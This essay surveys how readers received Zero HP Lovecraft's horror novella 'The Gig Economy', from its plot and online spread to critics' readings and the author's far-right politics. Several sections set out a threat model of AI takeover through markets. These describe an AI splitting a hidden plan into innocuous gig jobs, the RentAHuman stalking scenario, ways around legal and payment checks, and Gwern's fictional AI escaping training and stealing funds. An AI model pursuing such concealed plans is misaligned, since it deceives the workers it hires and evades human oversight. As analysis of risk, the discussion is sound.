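# How readers received Zero HP Lovecraft's "The Gig Economy"

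## The story, its author and how it spread online

"The Gig Economy" is a horror novella published for free on a WordPress blog in May 2018. Its narrator does odd jobs through an app and eventually discovers that the employer behind one of them is not quite human. The author uses the pseudonym Zero HP Lovecraft and keeps his real name secret.

The plot of "The Gig Economy" touches on one of the central worries in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The worry is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. This could happen through markets, without weapons. A system that could earn money and hire people could get a great deal done through workers who had no idea whom they were working for. The story has an employer of roughly that kind, so it is worth asking who has read it and what they thought of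 it.

### The author

The pen name is a pun on the initials of H. P. Lovecraft (1890–1937), the American pioneer of cosmic horror, a genre in which the hero slowly discovers that something unbearable lies underneath ordinary life. In games, "HP" stands for hit points, and a character with zero HP has taken all the damage it can. Salvator R. Tarnmoor, a pseudonymous poet and essayist, explains the pun in *Dying for Love of Power*, a long essay in Athwart on Zero HP Lovecraft's fiction, and adds that the writer is a computer programmer by profession.

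In an interview for Countere's *King of the Weird*, Zero HP Lovecraft said that he has a nine-to-five job and a family, and that very few people in his life know about his writing. He likes to write on his phone, often while out walking. He considers himself well to the right of most people and is "sort of comfortable" with the label neoreactionary, a term for followers of an online movement that rejects democracy and equality.

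"The Gig Economy" was the first of three novellas, followed by "God-Shaped Hole" in 2019 and "Don't Make Me Think" in 2021. Tarnmoor reads all three as versions of one story, in which a clever, isolated young man living among digital devices looks for something real behind them and is driven mad by what he finds.

### What happens in it

The story's opening, which the blogger Matthew Loftus reproduced in Mere Orthodoxy's *The Gig Economy* (2018), introduces a narrator who lives in his parents' basement. He is a NEET (not in education, employment or training), and online he pretends that he is only pretending to be one. He thinks the cyberpunk dystopia of older science fiction has arrived and turned out to be dull. People expected to be pirates with samurai swords but ended up arguing on platforms that farm them for advertising.

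He also sees corporations as organisms that signal to each other through markets and use brands to occupy places in our "Dunbar rings". The phrase refers to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who argued that people can keep up only a limited number of relationships, arranged in circles of decreasing closeness. He then compares the internet to an ocean where invisible creatures may eat people or colonise them. He has heard voices promise that a god at the bottom will end scarcity and make human beings interchangeable with capital. These three paragraphs already contain a good part of the plot.

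The app gives the protagonist random, humble assignments, and Tarnmoor compares it to TaskRabbit, a service for hiring strangers to run errands. The protagonist often picks up and delivers an unmarked package, and sometimes he oversees someone else doing a similar job. An employer can therefore hire both the courier and the courier's supervisor without ever appearing in person. In one line, the narrator fulfills "smart contracts", which are blockchain programs that release a payment once some condition is met. These make it even easier for the employer to stay out of sight.

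The narrator then accepts a different assignment, submitting to neurological experiments in what the story calls sensory refactorization. Programmers refactor code by reorganising its internal structure without changing what it does, and the experiment does something similar to his perception. He gains what he describes as "virtual senses", built on top of the old ones and independent of them. Tarnmoor interprets the new sense as, in effect, an ability to detect profit. In another passage, which the blogger David Yates quotes in his davidyat.es review, *The Gig Economy*, the narrator feels "as if all capital and data had become extensions of my body". This seems to describe the same change or a later stage of it.

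Meanwhile he has become obsessed with rare books from before the digital age, which he treats almost as charms. The story's technical reason is that a physical object is unalterable by default, while people go to enormous trouble to make entries unalterable on a distributed ledger, the shared record that underlies a cryptocurrency.

The books and the jobs turn out to be connected. The inhuman employer assigned the sensory experiment, and the secret of the employer's origin lies in an ancient codex, a bound manuscript that nobody has ever scanned. The story then turns to myth. It treats Mammon, the New Testament's name for wealth as a rival master to God, as a god in his own right, and it draws on the Tower of Babel, the Genesis story in which God confuses the languages of mankind. An infectious song is at the centre of the story. Whoever hears it becomes infinitely greedy, and their speech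 decays into near-words such as "figularshis" and "whicand".

Tarnmoor traces the premise to Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), where an ancient Sumerian language acts on human minds like a virus. He reads Mammon's babble as similarly starting with Mesopotamian cuneiform, then spreading through medieval copying rooms and Gutenberg's press to the internet. The novella ends in a deranged monologue whose last line is "The only way out is through!"

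So the employer's origins are much older than the computer. The plot leaves open whether it is a machine, a demon or the market itself, and a reader who wants a story about artificial intelligence has to decide. The plot is quite precise about how the arrangement works. Something inhuman posts jobs, people do them for the money, and one of those jobs alters the worker so that he perceives the world more as his employer would like.

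### A story made of posts

Tarnmoor estimates that about half of the novella is straight narration, two fifths is text from documents the protagonist comes across, and the remaining tenth or so is screenshots of smartphone app pages and of posts on Twitter, Reddit, Slack and the anonymous message board 4chan. Some of the screenshots advance the plot, while others only show the narrator's world. Tarnmoor explains that the background of such a life already consists of text, so a writer can paste in what an earlier novelist would have had to describe. Yates, however, thought most of the tweets were dispensable.

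The story also pastiches Lovecraft. One section starts by rewriting the famous first sentence of "The Call of Cthulhu" (1928), in which the narrator calls it merciful that the human mind cannot connect everything it contains. In the new version, the threat comes from machines that can make those connections, through "the ability of the cloud to correlate its contents".

The form also affected how the first readers encountered the story. In May 2018 it was the only post on the blog. According to Yates, it looks at first like a flowery, rambling blog entry, and readers discover that it is fiction when they search for the subreddits and cryptocurrencies it mentions and find that some don't exist. He apologised to anyone learning this from his review. A friend who shared the link without comment would have preserved the surprise but left very little evidence for anyone to find later.

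### The record of its spread

The publication date, 11 May 2018, comes from the story's web address. The address also ends in a "2", which WordPress adds when something else on the same blog already has that name. There may have been an earlier draft or upload, though there is no other evidence of one.

Yates's review came out on 22 May, eleven days later. It is fairly long and includes many quotations. Yates says he has some familiarity with financial-technology programmers, the kind of people who appear as characters. He found the story flawed but recommended it warmly. On 14 June Loftus linked to the story from "Doctors Without Boredom", his blog at Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian site. His only comment was that it was "a wild short story", and he followed this with its three opening paragraphs.

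The only post on an unknown writer's blog had received two public recommendations in five weeks. The two men have no visible connection, and neither said where he had found the link. It had evidently spread some way by then, since a reviewer of tech horror and a Christian blogger do not obviously read the same things. The number of other people who had seen it by June is unknown.

The author's interview with Countere suggests that he found his readers through Twitter. He said he did not think of himself as a writer when he started. He was using Twitter as "a confession box", did not expect anybody to care who he was, and was shocked when his writing began to find an audience. He started telling himself that he was a writer only months later, once he was posting more often. Early on, he sometimes told people he knew that he was writing a story, and he says he would have told no one if he had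 known how it would turn out. He was talking about his writing in general, and does not say which accounts shared "The Gig Economy" or whether most of his readers came first to that story or to his tweets.

According to the magazine's introduction, many people know Zero HP Lovecraft for the novellas and stories on the WordPress site, while others know him for his political Twitter account or his series of interviews with DC Miller.

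In November 2021, he released a hardcover collection, *They Had No Deepness of Earth*. Tarnmoor gives the release date as 10 November, but the author's Twitter announcement, which CoinGeek reproduced in an article about the book, is dated 11 November. The publisher was Canonic, a marketplace where writers sell their work for the cryptocurrency Bitcoin SV. Each buyer got a non-fungible token (NFT), a tradable certificate of ownership on a blockchain, and could redeem it for a leather-bound copy.

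The author told Countere that this first release ran to only 200 copies and that a larger one would come later. By 15 November he was directing "those who missed out" to owners willing to resell, so the edition seems to have sold out within about four days. This is the closest thing to a sales figure in the record. About 200 people, or fewer if some bought several copies, were keen enough to deal in tokens for a luxury object. That is little evidence of how many had read the free story three years earlier.

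Press claims from this period about the story's popularity should be treated with caution. CoinGeek called "The Gig Economy" "vastly popular" and said that critics and readers alike had rated it highly, but named none of them and gave no numbers. CoinGeek is a trade site that champions Bitcoin SV, the currency in which Canonic pays its authors, and the article reads as promotion. It also repeated, without attribution, a description of the author as "the most important fiction writer on Weird Right Twitter". Countere used the same words and credited Athwart. The phrase comes from the first sentence of Tarnmoor's essay, so its appearance in three publications reflects one critic's opinion. The CoinGeek article does show that its writer mentioned "The Gig Economy" first when introducing the author to cryptocurrency enthusiasts.

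At some point the blog moved to the newsletter platform Substack, as Yates noted in an undated footnote he added to his review. In June 2026, *Zero HP Lovecraft*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, gave the Substack's age as six years, which would mean it started in about 2020. Tarnmoor and Countere still described the fiction as being on a WordPress site around the end of 2021, so both sites were probably active for a while. People who discover the author through the newsletter today may not see the novella first, because it is not among the five recent posts in the directory entry. The newest of those posts is an open letter to people who voted for Kamala Harris.

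### The readers one would expect

"The Gig Economy", a story in which an ancient god hires freelancers through an app, seems likely to appeal to two online communities. The rationalists, who gathered around the forum LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten), have worried about the risks of AI since long before the subject was popular. The postrationalists are a looser group, mostly on Twitter, who grew out of the rationalists and give more weight to intuition, ritual and myth.

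No discussion of the story has turned up, however, on LessWrong, Slate Star Codex or its subreddit, postrationalist blogs, the programmers' forum Hacker News, or r/rational, a Reddit community for fiction about characters who reason carefully. This is weak evidence that such readers ignored it, because any discussion would be hard to find. The title is an everyday phrase from business journalism, so searching for it mostly brings up articles about Uber drivers, and searching for the author brings up H. P. Lovecraft. Links to the story may point to either of two addresses. People tend to recommend stories like this in comments under unrelated posts, where search engines often miss them. Twitter is the hardest place to search, because people delete tweets and whole accounts, and the author says his audience began there.

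Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist with a large following among rationalists, lists recommended fiction in the *‘Sci-Fi’ directory* on his website. "The Gig Economy" is missing from its index of titles, though some closely related stories are there. They include Bruce Sterling's "Maneki Neko", in which a computer network sends strangers on small errands for one another, and Scott Alexander's "Sort By Controversial", another internet horror story from 2018. Two others are about AI takeover: Gwern's own "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" and Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years". A reader with those tastes could easily have included Zero HP Lovecraft. But the index is a personal collection of things Gwern liked, including pages on the commercially available chairs in *Star Trek* and on how to make a raptor suit. The omission could mean that he disliked the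 novella or that he never came across it.

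## What readers think the story says about AI and markets

The two long responses found so far, David Yates's review and Salvator Tarnmoor's essay, do not treat "The Gig Economy" as a warning about AI takeover. Yates valued it as horror by someone who understands technology, and Tarnmoor thinks it is about money. No known reader has argued that it shows an AI taking over through markets, although its plot about a cursed song supports that reading better than one might expect.

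### Horror by someone who knows computers

Yates wrote on davidyat.es that "The Gig Economy" was the first horror story about technology and the internet he had read whose author clearly knew the subject and drew the fear from it. Its frightening things are what computers do when they work properly, such as connecting scattered facts that no person would have put together. A story about a haunted phone, by contrast, would usually work just as well with a haunted mirror.

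Yates himself compares the story to "deep dreaming" pictures. These come from a 2015 Google program that runs an image-recognition network on a photograph and strengthens whatever the network faintly detects, until clouds in the photograph fill with eyes and dogs' faces. Yates cannot look at one for more than a minute without getting spooked. He included one in his review and wrote underneath that the story's horror was the same.

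Yates quotes the narrator's explanation that deep learning systems are "just eyes that see hyperplanes of relatedness in high-dimensional vector spaces". The line is a fair test of the author's knowledge, and it is roughly right, though compressed. A deep learning system turns each picture or word into a long list of numbers, which act as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A hyperplane is a flat boundary that cuts such a space in two, as a line cuts a sheet of paper, and the system can sort things by which side they fall on. Passages like this annoyed Yates because he thought they displayed the author's learning without explaining much, though he allowed that the showing off might belong to the narrator.

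Yates also complained that the story's two narrators sound the same, as do the people they quote. He could not believe that financial-technology programmers would say "elanguescence", an old philosophical term for a gradual fading away, in casual conversation. He thought the pace changed abruptly a little past the midpoint and the ending became incoherent. He compared its meaning to an enormous ball of rubber bands, but he had had the same trouble with some of H. P. Lovecraft's stories and wondered whether the fault was his.

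The complaint about the ending is relevant to AI because the story reveals the employer's nature late. A reader who gets lost there will not finish with a clear idea of who was hiring. Yates never mentions AI takeover. His closest remark is that technology is becoming "impossible to control or even understand", which in 2018 could have referred to cryptocurrency or social media as easily as to AI.

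### A takeover by hiring

Suppose an AI has a plan nobody would help with if they knew all of it. It breaks the plan into jobs that each look harmless, posts them on an app and pays for them separately.

The jobs in the story can illustrate this. Suppose the unmarked package contains a part for the laboratory running the sensory experiment. The courier knows where to collect it, where to leave it and what the job pays. Another worker is paid to watch the courier and knows only that a package should change hands. The laboratory's staff know that a part has arrived and that a volunteer is due. The narrator accepts a listing for a neurological experiment and comes out with a sense for profit. They could all answer police questions truthfully and reveal almost nothing about how their jobs are connected.

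No one had to persuade the workers, because they didn't have to agree with the plan. Threats weren't needed either, because if a courier turns the job down, the listing stays up until someone else accepts it.

An employer that cannot see its workers can pay someone to check whether a courier delivered a package or only marked it as delivered. But the checker may also report work they didn't do, and hiring someone to check the checker leaves the same problem. A better method is to ask several strangers the same question and pay those whose answers match. This works as long as the strangers cannot contact each other to coordinate a lie, so the anonymity that hides the employer also helps keep the workers honest.

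Human organisers have done something similar. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. They later said they thought they were taking part in a prank. The police caught the women, but several North Korean suspects left the country.

This route to takeover is worrying because there may never be a moment when people would resist. People can refuse a monstrous order or switch off a hostile machine only if they know it exists. Here they would see many small transactions, each of which suited both sides.

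No known review, essay or forum post uses the novella in this way. The text allows this reading, but there is no evidence that any reader holds it.

### Money as the monster

Tarnmoor's essay in Athwart begins by contrasting Zero HP Lovecraft with the original Lovecraft, whose horror lay in heroes meeting things beyond the limits of human reason. Tarnmoor argues that for Zero HP Lovecraft, the problem is that reason has no such limits and so creates the nightmare that destroys it.

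The horror in "The Gig Economy" comes from abstraction. Money abstracts from useful things, since a price makes a loaf of bread and a haircut comparable by ignoring nearly everything about them. Language abstracts from what people see and touch, and the narrator's new sense for profit takes him a step further from the world. Tarnmoor thinks ordinary language then stops working, even in a person's dealings with himself, and is replaced by the babble of Mammon, the story's god of wealth. He compares this babble to legal language, which economic life depends on but few people other than lawyers can follow.

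This reading explains the rare books, which would serve little purpose in a story about takeover. The narrator treats them as a refuge from the digital world. Tarnmoor thinks the refuge is an illusion because the bound book was once the newest technology of abstraction, a point he takes from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. He adds that the first mass-produced object was a coin. If the world was never free of abstraction, the narrator has nowhere to go back to, and the closing cry that the only way out is through makes some sense. Yates had presumed that the final monologue was a sign of madness.

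Tarnmoor brings AI into the essay in a footnote on Mammon's babble, writing that the passage follows the "hyperstitional accelerationism" of the philosopher Nick Land. Land's circle used "hyperstition" to mean a fiction that makes itself come true. Land's accelerationism is the idea that capitalism and technology form one self-driving process that escapes human control. As Tarnmoor explains it, a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, reaches back from the future and uses capitalism to bring itself into existence.

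In *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, the journalist Matthew d'Ancona traces this to Land's long-held belief that "capitalism is AI". In his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", Land described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that must build itself out of its enemy's resources.

The idea does not require time travel. Companies that automate tend to beat companies that do not, and they spend some of the profits on more automation. Investors who expect thinking machines to be valuable put money into building them, so their expectation helps to produce the machines. This would also be a takeover through markets, but unlike the one with the couriers, it would have no hidden employer and no plan to split up.

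Tarnmoor doesn't develop the thought beyond the footnote, but Zero HP Lovecraft's own remarks give it some support. His Countere interview is undated, but it probably took place around the end of 2021, since it describes his November 2021 collection as his most recent work. Asked about technology's effect on society, he discussed what he called the "techno-capital takeoff", the point at which technology replaces people and sustains its own development. Land writes about the same subject in similar terms.

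He doubted that the takeoff would happen. He said that building anything from a moon rocket to an AI takes intelligent people working together, and that advanced economies such as Singapore are using up these people, who have too few children. He also said that all the AI he had encountered was "terrible and not close to human performance", and that a paradigm shift would be needed before anyone really had to worry about machines phasing humans out. Five years later, AI systems do a large share of the programming in his line of work.

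Zero HP Lovecraft had a low opinion of AI at the end of 2021, so he probably did not mean his 2018 novella as a forecast of AI takeover. Other people can still use it as one, but they would have to argue for themselves that it fits.

### An AI, a demon or the market

The story's opening, which Loftus reproduced, leaves open what the employer might be. People will "discover or build" the god promised at the bottom of the internet, which would be an AI if they build it and something older if they discover it. The narrator's picture of corporations as organisms suggests that the employer could also be the market.

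He also names shoggoths among the creatures that may be lurking online. In H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, these are shapeless slaves that rebelled against their makers. Several years after the novella came out, the shoggoth became a popular joke image for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes an essay that he and the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote about the joke. They think the joke is apt because a language model simplifies and repurposes a vast mass of human writing. But they consider such models recent and still minor members of an older family of monsters that includes the market system. Readers who agree with them have less reason to choose between AI and the market when interpreting the story.

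Whether the employer is an AI or the market still matters to the takeover reading. An AI runs on computers that somebody pays for, so people could in principle find it and turn it off, which they can't do with the market. But the market has no particular goal and would not place a listing for a neurological experiment. The employer in the story does place one, and its origin is hidden in a book that nobody has scanned. That looks like the behavior of a single being with a purpose. The weak point in Tarnmoor's reading is that money as such does not hire people for specific jobs.

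If the employer has a purpose, it could be an AI or a demon, and the ancient manuscript makes a demon more likely. The most natural reading is probably that Mammon is a demon who behaves as an AI might. On that reading, the novella is an analogy for AI takeover, and the analogy can fail wherever the demon has powers that a computer program would lack.

The song is such a power. The greed it causes spreads from person to person at no cost to the employer. A real employer would have to keep paying workers, who could quit, ask for more money, or tell a friend in the police about a strange package. The song removes all these problems by changing what people want, so it brings back the coercion that the takeover reading was supposed to do without. The sensory experiment has some of the same effect.

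Part of the mechanism still holds, because wages are enough to get the narrator to the laboratory. He runs his errands for ordinary pay and signs up for the experiment as another assignment on the app. The song would make people poor employees, since a courier whose speech has decayed into "figularshis" cannot report whether the package arrived.

### Hiring people in 2026

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a site where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hire humans for work in the physical world. No published reader seems to have connected the site with "The Gig Economy", but it allows a rough test of how plausible the story's employer is.

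RentAHuman attracted workers easily. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* reports that the founders built the site in a day and a half and woke up after the launch to 130 applicants. Within two more days the number had passed 145,000. Getting paid work through the site is harder, and the reporter for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, quotes the same reporter's complaint about incessant messages from an AI employer, which seems less discreet than the story's Mammon.

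By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who had registered as a worker. The jobs he lists are small and sometimes peculiar, such as checking that a shop's address existed, or finding a tree that looked thirsty and watering it.

He also describes how a stalker could use such a site, in an invented example that closely resembles the story's chain of couriers. Someone instructs an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to confirm when that person leaves a building in the morning, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and another to note which car is outside a house at night. Only the agent and whoever instructed it see the pattern. The site releases each payment automatically once the job is marked complete, much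 like the smart contracts that Zero HP Lovecraft's narrator fulfils.

Whether the law could stop this depends partly on finding someone to hold responsible. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and the workers did not know what they were part of. Somebody connected the agent to the site, but as the JURIST commentary points out, criminal guilt generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and civil liability requires foreseeable harm. An agent with a broad goal may write an unlawful instruction that its owner never saw and could not have predicted. Courts might well extend existing rules to cover the owner. But liability mostly works after the harm is done, and through fear of punishment, which may mean little to an AI acting for itself.

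Payment is a better obstacle, because banks check who owns an account and can freeze the money. Built In reported that workers received cryptocurrency, but the lawyer found ordinary cards and bank transfers on the payment page. In his own case, the site screened the worker. While registering, before he had applied for any jobs, he learned that paid ones were not available in Iran. A filter like that can exclude him even though he is harmless, and still admit a harmful agent whose owner has a valid credit card.

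An AI could also hide behind a company. The commentary cites a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a corporation gradually replaces its staff with machines, leaves its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owners. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law would prevent this and that outsiders would hardly notice. Such a company could hold a bank account and sign contracts. In practice, somebody has to fill in the forms, and the police can question them, so the employer would need at least one person who knew a little more than the couriers.

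The firm that runs the AI model can also cut off an agent that misbehaves, but this check may not last. In issue 443 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects companies to lose all the control they have through their own platforms once models that anyone can download are good enough to power such agents.

These checks would probably slow down an employer like Mammon and force it to use somebody else's name. They are least useful against a handful of cheap errands, which is all the novella's plot needs. An AI that wanted lasting control over human affairs would need far more, including buildings, machinery and large sums of money, all of which leave records and attract attention. The story doesn't explain how an AI could get from the errands to that control, and this is its largest gap as a picture of takeover.

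### Why an AI might not bother with wages

In Gwern's 2022 story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, an AI called Clippy escapes from a training run. It considers honest work but rejects it, and instead exploits a flaw in a new cryptocurrency that lets it create coins undetected. It sells the coins for several hundred million dollars and spends the money on rented computing power, at about 50 million dollars an hour. Identity checks barely delay it, because it uses stolen credentials and human go-betweens, and it generates a face when a cloud company's sales staff want a video call. Neither Gwern nor any known reader has compared the story with "The Gig Economy", and the novella is not in the list of related fiction below Gwern's story.

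Clippy does use the labour market a little, by paying some computer users to hack themselves. It also considers earning money legitimately as an outsourcing company, but that would take too long. Within days it has broken into about a billion devices. When its money runs low, it steals another half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency, so it can keep buying things without ever having to earn the money.

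If Gwern's picture is right, the patient employer of "The Gig Economy" looks implausible, since a capable AI could simply steal what it needed. But Clippy hurries because it does not know whether its makers have noticed its escape, and it fears that they are already hunting for it. It calculates that if nobody has noticed, working stealthily for years or even decades would be more likely to succeed. Gwern's narrator calls Clippy's failure to know which situation it is in the biggest mistake it will ever make. An AI that felt safe would therefore have a reason to prefer the slow approach, with its small payments and unmarked packages, and Tarnmoor says Mammon has been at work since the time of cuneiform.

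## How readers deal with the author's politics

The two people who publicly recommended "The Gig Economy" in the weeks after it came out did not mention its author's politics. David Yates's review on davidyat.es discusses the prose, the jokes and the ending, and Matthew Loftus's post at Mere Orthodoxy is one line followed by an extract. They may not have known the author's politics, since the blog contained only that story and neither man mentions the author's Twitter account.

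Anyone who looks up the author today finds a political writer as well as a storyteller, and has to decide how much that matters.

### What the author says he believes

When Countere told Zero HP Lovecraft that people had called his views "alt-right", he said he tends to avoid labels. Apart from "neoreactionary", he sometimes uses "dissident", though he thinks that word puts a person outside the range of acceptable opinion. He was more direct about economics, saying he is pro-market and doesn't care for people who oppose markets.

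He also thought right-wing memes had a large effect in the 2016 presidential election. One of his examples was #draftourdaughters, a hoax campaign that made it look as though Hillary Clinton wanted to conscript women. He believed the platforms had since changed their algorithms to prevent anything similar, and he hoped for social media on a blockchain, where nobody could remove a post.

His views on religion are more unusual. He grew up Protestant and still reads the Bible, but he no longer goes to church, and he thinks Christianity has lost the culture war. Countere's introduction quotes his ambition to create "a new history, a new aesthetic, and a new religion". Tarnmoor, writing in Athwart, quotes a similar line from an essay that Zero HP Lovecraft wrote for The American Mind, the online magazine of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. In it he promises a church unlike the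 old ones, whose men "will resemble the men of old, because our God is very old, indeed". As Tarnmoor explains it, the new religion is meant to avoid the slide into progressive politics that the author sees in Christianity.

Zero HP Lovecraft has kept writing about religion. A Hacking State podcast episode about Christianity and Nietzsche links to a series on his Substack called "Toward a Functionalist Understanding of Religion". A functionalist asks what a religion does for a society and leaves aside whether it is true. This approach suits his hope of designing a religion.

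The interview is fairly mild, and someone who read nothing else might not see why the author's politics are controversial. The journalist Sohrab Ahmari gives a harsher picture in his 2024 New Statesman article *America’s dime-store Nietzscheans*. He describes a movement of young right-wing intellectuals who believe that genetics and IQ tests have revealed a natural hierarchy of races, and that democracy defies it. He calls Zero HP Lovecraft a "leading light" of this movement and quotes him dismissing rap and R&B in openly racist terms.

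Ahmari mainly argues that such ideas appeal to educated city professionals who feel shut out of the mainstream, and have little to do with the rural poor. A computer programmer who lives in a city and keeps his opinions from his colleagues fits that description. But Ahmari does not mention the novellas, so his article is evidence of the author's politics and reputation, not of how people read the fiction.

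### Readers who like the politics

Some readers see Zero HP Lovecraft's politics as a reason to read him. According to Wikipedia's article *Jonathan Keeperman*, Zero HP Lovecraft and Curtis Yarvin, the best-known neoreactionary writer, judged the Passage Prize, an online writing and art competition that offered $20,000 in cryptocurrency. The far-right publisher Passage, which Keeperman runs, grew out of the competition in 2021. Ahmari wrote his article after The Guardian revealed that Keeperman was behind a well-known anonymous account.

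Passage has since become fairly prominent. The Bulwark's *Inside the Meltdown of a Right-Wing Publisher* (2026) calls it the leading publishing house of an authoritarian "New Right" associated with the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance. Most of the article concerns bad management, including complaints from authors who say they never received their royalties. It does not name Zero HP Lovecraft. Journalists have covered the circle that made him a judge of other people's writing much more than they have covered his own writing.

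### Preferring the stories to the tweets

Tarnmoor admires the fiction and finds it "far more persuasive" than the Twitter persona. He describes the persona as the pose of a reactionary prophet and groups it with Bronze Age Pervert and Mencius Moldbug, Yarvin's former pen name.

Tarnmoor argues that the stories undermine the author's tweets, which goes further than what people usually mean by separating art from the artist, that they can enjoy one and ignore the other. If the world works as it does in the stories, the tweets are a waste of time. Someone who argues about politics every day presumably thinks that arguing can change something, but nothing the characters do in the novellas changes anything for the better. In "Don't Make Me Think", outlaws rebel against brain implants that control people, and their rebellion only strengthens the authorities.

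He guesses that the contradiction comes from the author's profession. A programmer can see natural selection as an algorithm that finds the fittest species, and the market as one that finds the most efficient price. Neither seems open to change. Politics might be a third algorithm, one that people could change, so he reads the author's long Twitter threads as attempts to "debug our civilization".

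This is a clever way to admire the fiction without accepting the politics, but it doesn't address the racism that most other critics object to. Tarnmoor calls H. P. Lovecraft "hyper-racist" in his second paragraph, but when discussing the living author's ideas about race, he mentions only "politically incorrect findings" in fields that include "human biodiversity", the far right's name for claims about inborn differences between races. He disputes that the persona's hopes are realistic but never says whether its beliefs about race are false or cruel.

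Other praise doesn't mention the author's politics. Countere quotes the underground writer Delicious Tacos, who loves Zero HP Lovecraft "because he attempts insane shit and pulls it off". This is a judgment of his nerve and technique that doesn't depend on his politics.

### A pro-market author and a monstrous market

The opposite view is that an author's politics gets into everything he writes. "The Gig Economy" fits this view awkwardly, because its author dislikes opponents of the market but wrote a story in which greed destroys human speech.

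Someone who read the story without knowing the author could easily take him for a left-winger. The narrator says he spends his free time reading Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, French philosophers who wrote a famous attack on capitalism and psychoanalysis, but admits he is really playing shooting games with the PDF open on his other monitor. Tarnmoor writes of the flow of capital "melting everything solid into air", which echoes the *Communist Manifesto*.

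The contradiction is smaller than it looks, however. According to Tarnmoor, the persona believes that the market knows more than any man, so nobody should interfere with it. That is close to a description of a god, and Mammon may be the same idea without the reassurance. People can think that markets allocate goods better than governments do and still find it unnerving that nobody is in charge of them.

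The author's politics may also show in what the story leaves out. A socialist could have written much of the plot, but would probably have hinted that the couriers might organise or that a government might ban the app. The novella's last line, "The only way out is through!", contains no such hint, and it suits an accelerationist who thinks capitalism cannot be stopped. This is weak evidence, though, because cosmic horror rarely offers a remedy.

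The case is stronger for the second novella, "God-Shaped Hole", which is about sex and contains long descriptions of virtual-reality pornography. Tarnmoor thinks its portrait of female sexuality has some truth in it but says that the story "sees women as entirely false". This criticism is much closer to the complaints people make about the Twitter account. A reader who finds nothing objectionable in "The Gig Economy" may still object to some of the author's other fiction.

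His politics also affects what he says about AI. He doubted the techno-capital takeoff because of a shortage of capable people, and he told Countere that this shortage is genetic because those who build technology are not passing on their "intelligence genes". Anyone who quotes him as a sceptic about AI is therefore quoting an argument about heredity. The plot of "The Gig Economy" doesn't depend on that argument, so a reader can use its hidden employer as a picture of AI takeover while rejecting his beliefs about genes.

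### A reader who turned away

Xenogothic's *Neoreactionary Postmodernism* (2023), a post on a left-wing blog about philosophy and culture, is the clearest record of a reader losing enthusiasm for the author. The blogger remembers that Zero HP Lovecraft's Twitter account "captivated much of the blogosphere" when it first appeared, and that almost everyone praised his first story as a deeply original continuation of H. P. Lovecraft's work that brought the older writer's anxieties up to date. The blogger had forgotten the story's title, but it must be "The Gig Economy" if it was the first story on Zero HP Lovecraft's blog.

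By 2023 the blogger considered the Twitter account a "monstrous cesspit of racism and misogyny". Few people, at least on the left, would now admit to having been enthralled by the fiction.

The blogger wrote this from memory almost five years later and named no other readers. But they had no reason to exaggerate the success of a writer who had blocked them on Twitter, so the account is decent evidence that a circle of theory bloggers once admired the story. Many of them were still interested in Nick Land, the philosopher of accelerationism, who had moved from the left-wing avant-garde to the far right. A horror story about capital with jokes about Deleuze would have suited them well.

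The blogger grants that the story was effective on first reading and never says it was bad after all, but adds that they do not miss this part of the internet. What changed was who a reader would be associated with for praising it. If others felt the same, people could have stopped praising the story publicly without changing their minds about it, and a search for recommendations today would underestimate how many liked it.

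Xenogothic also has a theory about the politics, adapted from the cultural critic Mark Fisher, who thought H. P. Lovecraft hated the avant-garde but could not keep its strangeness out of his own stories. Xenogothic argues that today's online reactionaries have the reverse problem, because they consider themselves the avant-garde and despise "normies", people who lead conventional lives, yet the tradition they defend is largely such a life. This fits rather well with the Countere interview, in which Zero HP Lovecraft describes himself as "a normie in real life" and says the tension between this and his secret life fuels his writing.

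No example has turned up of a rationalist or technologist refusing to recommend the story because of its author, or sharing it with a warning. Some may well exist, since a warning in a forum comment would be as hard to find as a recommendation. Readers also have more reason to add a warning now than in 2018, because a link to the novella used to lead only to that story, while a link to the author's Substack also leads to his political writing.

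### The other Lovecraft

Readers have been having a similar argument about H. P. Lovecraft for years, and the author invited the comparison when he chose his name. The name may also have been a political signal. 421's *Yarvin, Houellebecq, Land, Fisher* explains that the new right has used Cthulhu as a metaphor since about 2008. Yarvin wrote that Cthulhu may swim slowly but "always swims to the Left", meaning that history drifts towards progressive politics however often conservatives win.

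From 1975 to 2015 the winners of the World Fantasy Award received a caricature bust of H. P. Lovecraft. Martijn Loos describes its removal in *Staying with Lovecraft's Trouble* (2021), a master's thesis at Utrecht University. After the novelist Nnedi Okorafor won in 2011, a friend showed her a 1912 poem in which Lovecraft called Black people "semi-humans". She wrote that she felt conflicted about having his head in her home. In 2014 the writer Daniel José Older started a petition to replace the bust with one of Octavia Butler, and a year later the organisers switched to a tree in front of a moon. S. T. Joshi, the leading Lovecraft scholar, returned his two awards in protest.

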